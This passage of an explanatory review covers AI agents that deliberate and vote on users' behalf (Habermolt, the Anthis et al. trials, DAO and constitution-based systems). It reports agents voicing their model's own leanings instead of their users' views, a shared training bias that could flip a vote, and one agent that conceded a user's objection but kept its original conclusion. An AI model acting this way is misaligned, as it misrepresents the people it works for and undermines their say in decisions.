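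A trial closer to the ventilator dispute would ask people with opposed values to score some options, work with a mediator to find new ones, and then choose one under a rule that bound them to the result. The researchers could check whether the chosen option was Pareto efficient and individually rational. Repeating the dispute with open conversation, with the Habermas Machine's private rounds and with a human mediator would separate the effect of the procedure from that of the mediator's skill.

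## A public platform where agents deliberate for people

In the trials of AI mediators, people had to write, rank and criticise for themselves, which limits how many decisions they can join. Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues built a public website where an AI agent does this work for each user, and *Habermolt* reports what happened when people used it. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

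### How the platform works

Each agent interviews its user in a chat and decides what to record in its memory, a free-text profile it uses in every deliberation. If the user directs the agent to a topic, it interviews them about that topic before taking part. Otherwise, it looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins on its own where it judges that it knows the user's views well enough.

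In each deliberation, the agent does the following:

1. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
2. It reads all the opinions and may draft a consensus statement if it thinks an important position is missing.
3. It ranks all the drafts, and Schulze's method picks a winner from the agents' rankings.

The agents never talk to one another. Fixed rules govern the form of the ballots and how they are counted, and the winning statement is not binding. The interviews, memories, opinions, drafts and the ranking on each ballot depend on the models' training and prompts.

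### How late arrivals reopen the result

A deliberation has no rounds and stays open unless its creator closes it. Agents can join at any time, and users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, drafts and rankings. The software recounts the ballots after each change.

Schulze's method needs complete rankings, so each new draft makes every earlier ranking incomplete. The software puts the new draft in the middle of each existing ranking, and the agents can move it when they next become active. In a divided group this placement can decide the result, although the researchers call the middle an unbiased starting position.

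Suppose U, P and E have ranked the three original ventilator rules, and someone then adds a fourth, first-come, first-served (F). All three agents prefer both X (most lives) and Z (the lottery) to F. On a ballot with four places, the middle could mean second or third place.

| Agent | Ballot with F second | Ballot with F third |
|---|---|---|
| U (welfare) | X, F, Y, Z | X, Y, F, Z |
| P (priority) | Y, F, Z, X | Y, Z, F, X |
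| E (equality) | Z, F, X, Y | Z, X, F, Y |

On these three ballots, F beats every other rule by two votes to one if it is placed second, and loses to each of them by the same margin if it is placed third. F could therefore win before any of the three agents had considered it.

The error disappears once the agents rank F themselves, but it isn't clear how soon they do so. The researchers found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation and took this to mean that agents rarely revise their rankings, but the database may keep only the latest version. A hospital could avoid the problem by leaving a new option out of the count until every agent had ranked it.

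### Whether the opinions reflect the users

The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, because they had no direct measure of whether agents represented their users faithfully. If agents express what is particular to their users, their opinions should vary. The researchers turned each opinion into a list of numbers and compared the lists in pairs, on a scale where identical texts would score 1.

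| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| On software the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents wrote more similar opinions on their own than after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had a substantial profile to draw on. The agents that users ran elsewhere probably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. The researchers suspect that language models respond alike on these topics, and that agents express the model's own leanings instead of what they know about their users.

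Agents with longer profiles wrote slightly less distinctive opinions, with a correlation of +0.15 between the length of a profile and how similar the agent's opinion was to the others. The researchers caution that users with long profiles may be a narrower group who really do think alike.

The comparison with interviews has a similar weakness. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who choose a topic may have more unusual views on it than users whose agents joined unprompted. Agents are also instructed to say they have no clear position when the profile gives no guidance, and many such statements in the same words would raise the similarity score. A better test would have an agent write an opinion from memory, interview the same user on the topic, write a second opinion, and then ask the user which was closer to their view.

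An interview can also distort a user's opinion. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online. A more varied set of opinions could therefore partly reflect the different questions agents asked.

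### What the vote guarantees

The guarantees of Schulze's method apply only to the ballots it counts. On Habermolt, agents cast those ballots, so the guarantees apply to users' preferences only to the extent that agents rank drafts as their users would. The same limit applies to the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings.

A shared bias in the models is more dangerous than random error. Suppose 100 users must choose between rule X and the lottery, and 55 of them prefer the lottery. If each agent has a 20 percent chance of reversing its user's preference, about 20 ballots will be wrong, but the lottery should still win by about 53 to 47. Suppose instead that 20 percent of agents on each side ignore their users and vote for X because their training biased them towards it. Only 11 ballots are wrong, since the other 9 users affected wanted X anyway, but X wins by 56 to 44.

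The platform's ranking prompt can also give all agents the same bias, because it requires them to rank vague statements low as well as judge how well each draft fits the user's values. A user who prefers a vague statement to a precise one they oppose may therefore get a ballot that ranks the precise one higher.

Schulze's method protects against near-copies of a statement but not against extra voters. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could pull the result their way by sending in several agents or by pushing an agent towards a more extreme position. The platform would need a way to limit each person to one agent.

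The outcome also need not be individually rational, since a user may prefer no statement to the one chosen. Agents rank the drafts only against one another and cannot mark on the ballot which ones their users would consider worse than no statement.

### Ten ways to produce one statement

The researchers worried that letting agents both write and rank the drafts would encourage them to write whatever was likely to win, so they compared Habermolt's method with nine others, using the agents' opinions and profiles from ten deliberations. Some of these methods produced the statement directly from the opinions with a single call to a language model. In others, one model wrote a set of drafts and the agents only ranked them.

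Two judge models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results. For representativeness, a judge read an agent's profile and opinion and decided whether that agent would find a method's statement closer to its views than the statement from a standard single call. The score is the share of comparisons the method won, excluding verdicts that changed with the order of the two statements. The standard call scores 0.50 by definition.

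The judges scored actionability from 1 to 5. A statement of pure principle, such as "We must prioritise ethical AI", scores 1. A statement scores 4 if it names who must do what and sets at least one binding detail, such as a deadline.

| Method | Representativeness: GPT judge | Representativeness: Claude judge | Actionability: GPT judge | Actionability: Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, standard prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
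| Single call, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single call, told to find a strongly held position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's drafts and rankings, Schulze count | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's drafts and rankings, Bradley–Terry count | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Model writes varied drafts, agents rank them | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Model writes drafts of strongly held positions, agents rank them | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
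| Agents draft from their own user's opinion, then rank | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same drafts, a model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Same drafts, a model picks the one most open to disagreement | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges rated Habermolt's own method the most representative, while the single call with instructions to be specific was the most actionable. The researchers conclude that the two qualities trade off. A statement acceptable to every agent has to stay close to what they already share, and naming an actor or a deadline gives some of them a reason to object. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest, which rewards bland statements that nobody opposes.

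But the size of the trade-off depended on the judge. The GPT judge scored the specific statement much lower than Habermolt's on representativeness, 0.26 against 0.62. The Claude judge scored it almost as high, 0.87 against 0.93, and nearly twice as high on actionability. The claim that agents do not recognise the specific statement as their own therefore rests mainly on the GPT judge's scores. The users did not rate any of the statements for this comparison.

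Changing the counting rule made little difference. The Bradley–Terry method, which uses the rankings to estimate a strength for each draft and picks the strongest, scored within 0.05 of Schulze's method on representativeness and within 0.1 on actionability. Changing the prompt for a single call had a much larger effect.

The methods that separated writing from ranking scored badly, but the experiment doesn't show that the separation was the cause. Their prompts asked for varied or strongly held positions, whereas Habermolt's drafting prompt asks for common ground. Habermolt's drafts and rankings had also accumulated over weeks, while the other methods had a single round. A fair test would give every method the same drafting prompt and the same amount of time, and change only who writes the drafts.

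The researchers suggest combining two methods, for example by having a model make the winning statement more specific. In the ventilator dispute, "save lives while protecting the worst off" could become a rule that reserves 20 percent of the machines for the sickest patients. But the agents would have voted only for the first version, and P and U might disagree strongly about the 20 percent. The new version would need its own vote before the voting rule's guarantees applied to it.

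### How often users correct their agents

Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only 8 had revised one. Low and Duys think that people don't bother to check when nothing depends on the result, though the low rate could also mean that agents represent people well.

To bring users back, the platform emails them each week about one thing their agent has done. A language model uses the agent's memory to choose the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user. The model can catch an opinion that conflicts with the memory but may miss an error in the memory itself, such as a misunderstanding in the original interview.

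The clearest evidence about what agents get wrong comes from 12 exchanges in which users explained what they wanted changed. About half of the comments followed an email about actions that the researchers had selected as risky, so the exchanges do not show how often agents make mistakes. Users asked for three main kinds of correction:

- Some softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure.
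- Some added a position that the agent had left out, such as support for open-source models alongside proprietary ones.
- One wanted plainer language and complained, "I don't even know what this is saying."

The platform's instructions may contribute to the first two problems. They require the agent to open with a clear claim and prohibit it from using words such as "however" or presenting both sides. This is meant to prevent bland summaries, but it also removes the qualifications from a user's opinion.

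Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had also rewritten part of the text by hand. In one of the abandoned exchanges, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its new version but kept its original conclusion in favour of world government.

Correcting an agent's memory affects only what the agent does later. If P's agent had misstated P's view in 50 deliberations, P would have to find and fix each misstatement. The platform also can't distinguish corrections of mistakes from changes of mind, and only mistakes are a reason to change earlier opinions.

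### Agents that discuss and a model that decides

Habermolt's agents vote without discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents that discuss a policy but never vote. An agent interviews each person, then joins four other agents in a text discussion. Each agent sends one message per round, in a fixed order. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, revises a draft, and its last draft becomes the policy. So although the turns are fixed, the decision depends on the Policy Writer's training and prompt.

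The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people about rules for groups of AI agents working together. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time. But they also found it in the policy of a group they had not joined 69 percent of the time, which means that much of this success did not depend on representation.

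The researchers then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, a task that made conflict unavoidable. They measured how similar the final budget was to the budget each simulated person wanted. If a person wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group settles on 25 percent each, a fifth of the money is not where that person wants it, so the similarity is 80.

In one set of 6,000 discussions, where all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0 for people's own groups and 68.8 for groups they had not joined. Being represented raised similarity by about 6 points. The next table compares this with the effects of other changes, using the researchers' estimates. The figures for message length and cooperativeness extend the average effect across the whole range tested.

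| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group | 6.2 points |
| Telling it to write about 100 words per message, not 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Telling it to be as uncooperative as possible, not as cooperative as possible | about 3.1 points |
| Telling it to argue for exact percentages | 2.5 points |
| Telling it to ask for more than the person wants | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth in each round, not first | 1.8 points |

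Telling an agent to be long-winded or stubborn could thus add about half as much influence as having an agent at all. In a similar experiment with models from five developers, the same changes raised an agent's influence, and the choice of model mattered more than it did among the Gemini models. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, so people with identical views could have unequal influence because their agents ran on different models. On Habermolt, by contrast, every agent has one ballot however much it writes, although a long opinion might still influence the drafts.

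Exaggerating worked no better than asking for exact percentages. This is encouraging, but an average over one style of exaggeration doesn't show that the procedure is strategy-proof.

The agents also had no power to accept or reject a proposal. The Policy Writer had instructions to change at least one priority by ten points or more in most revisions, including the last, unless the group clearly favoured the current draft. The final budget could therefore contain a large change that no agent had a chance to oppose.

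In the main human trial, 746 people in the United States each tried three processes in random order, on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them. In the third process, a single model interviewed them and then wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction on a 10-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single model.

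Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, using the most favourable of their three measures of satisfaction. On the 10-point scale, it closed only a little over half. Participants rated having a representative about as fair as taking part directly.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said themselves. They judged this after a short interview and a short discussion, and the trial did not check their judgement against an independent measure. One participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled", and people whose agents were told to be less cooperative liked being represented more than other participants did.

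Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct participation. People may value taking part for its own sake, in which case more accurate agents would not remove the preference. The direct discussion involved only one human, so the trial did not compare representation with a real public meeting. When asked to choose between an agent and a discussion with other people, participants split evenly.

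Delegation may also deprive people of the chance to change their minds. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. However, those represented by agents could follow the discussion as it happened, while most Habermolt users are absent when their agents contribute.

### Other systems that carry people's values into a decision

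Some online organisations have given agents a more direct role. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote with digital tokens and software carries out many of the decisions. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of the UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders according to rules set in advance. Such rules leave less to an agent's interpretation than an interview does, but they cover only choices that someone anticipated.

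Deployed examples are less common than these projects' language suggests. The survey *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 23 projects in which "governance" means that token holders can vote, and 11 that set rules for what agents may do. Only 10 describe agents that take part in governance themselves.

Another approach gives agents political platforms, as parties have. *GG23 DeepGov* announced an experiment with configurable "AI politicians" in a funding round for public goods, backed by 25,000 dollars. According to *DeepGov*, the organisers planned for three of them to read every project description, use their stated values to propose how to divide the money, and publish their reasoning. A voter would not have to trust an agent's memory of an interview, but might find that none of the three platforms matched their views.

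Simocracy is a project that makes AI agents to represent people in group decisions. Each person writes a constitution for their agent. In Simocracy's *Bhutan AI Residency* (2026), this takes about five minutes and covers the person's values, priorities and red lines, such as keeping public funding public. Because people write the text themselves, no interviewer can misread their answers, but five minutes of writing will leave many topics uncovered.

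Red lines would also be hard to respect in a vote like Habermolt's. If the person behind E wrote that any rule without a lottery was unacceptable, E could only rank those rules last, and one of them could still win. The hospital would need a separate step to remove options that cross a red line.
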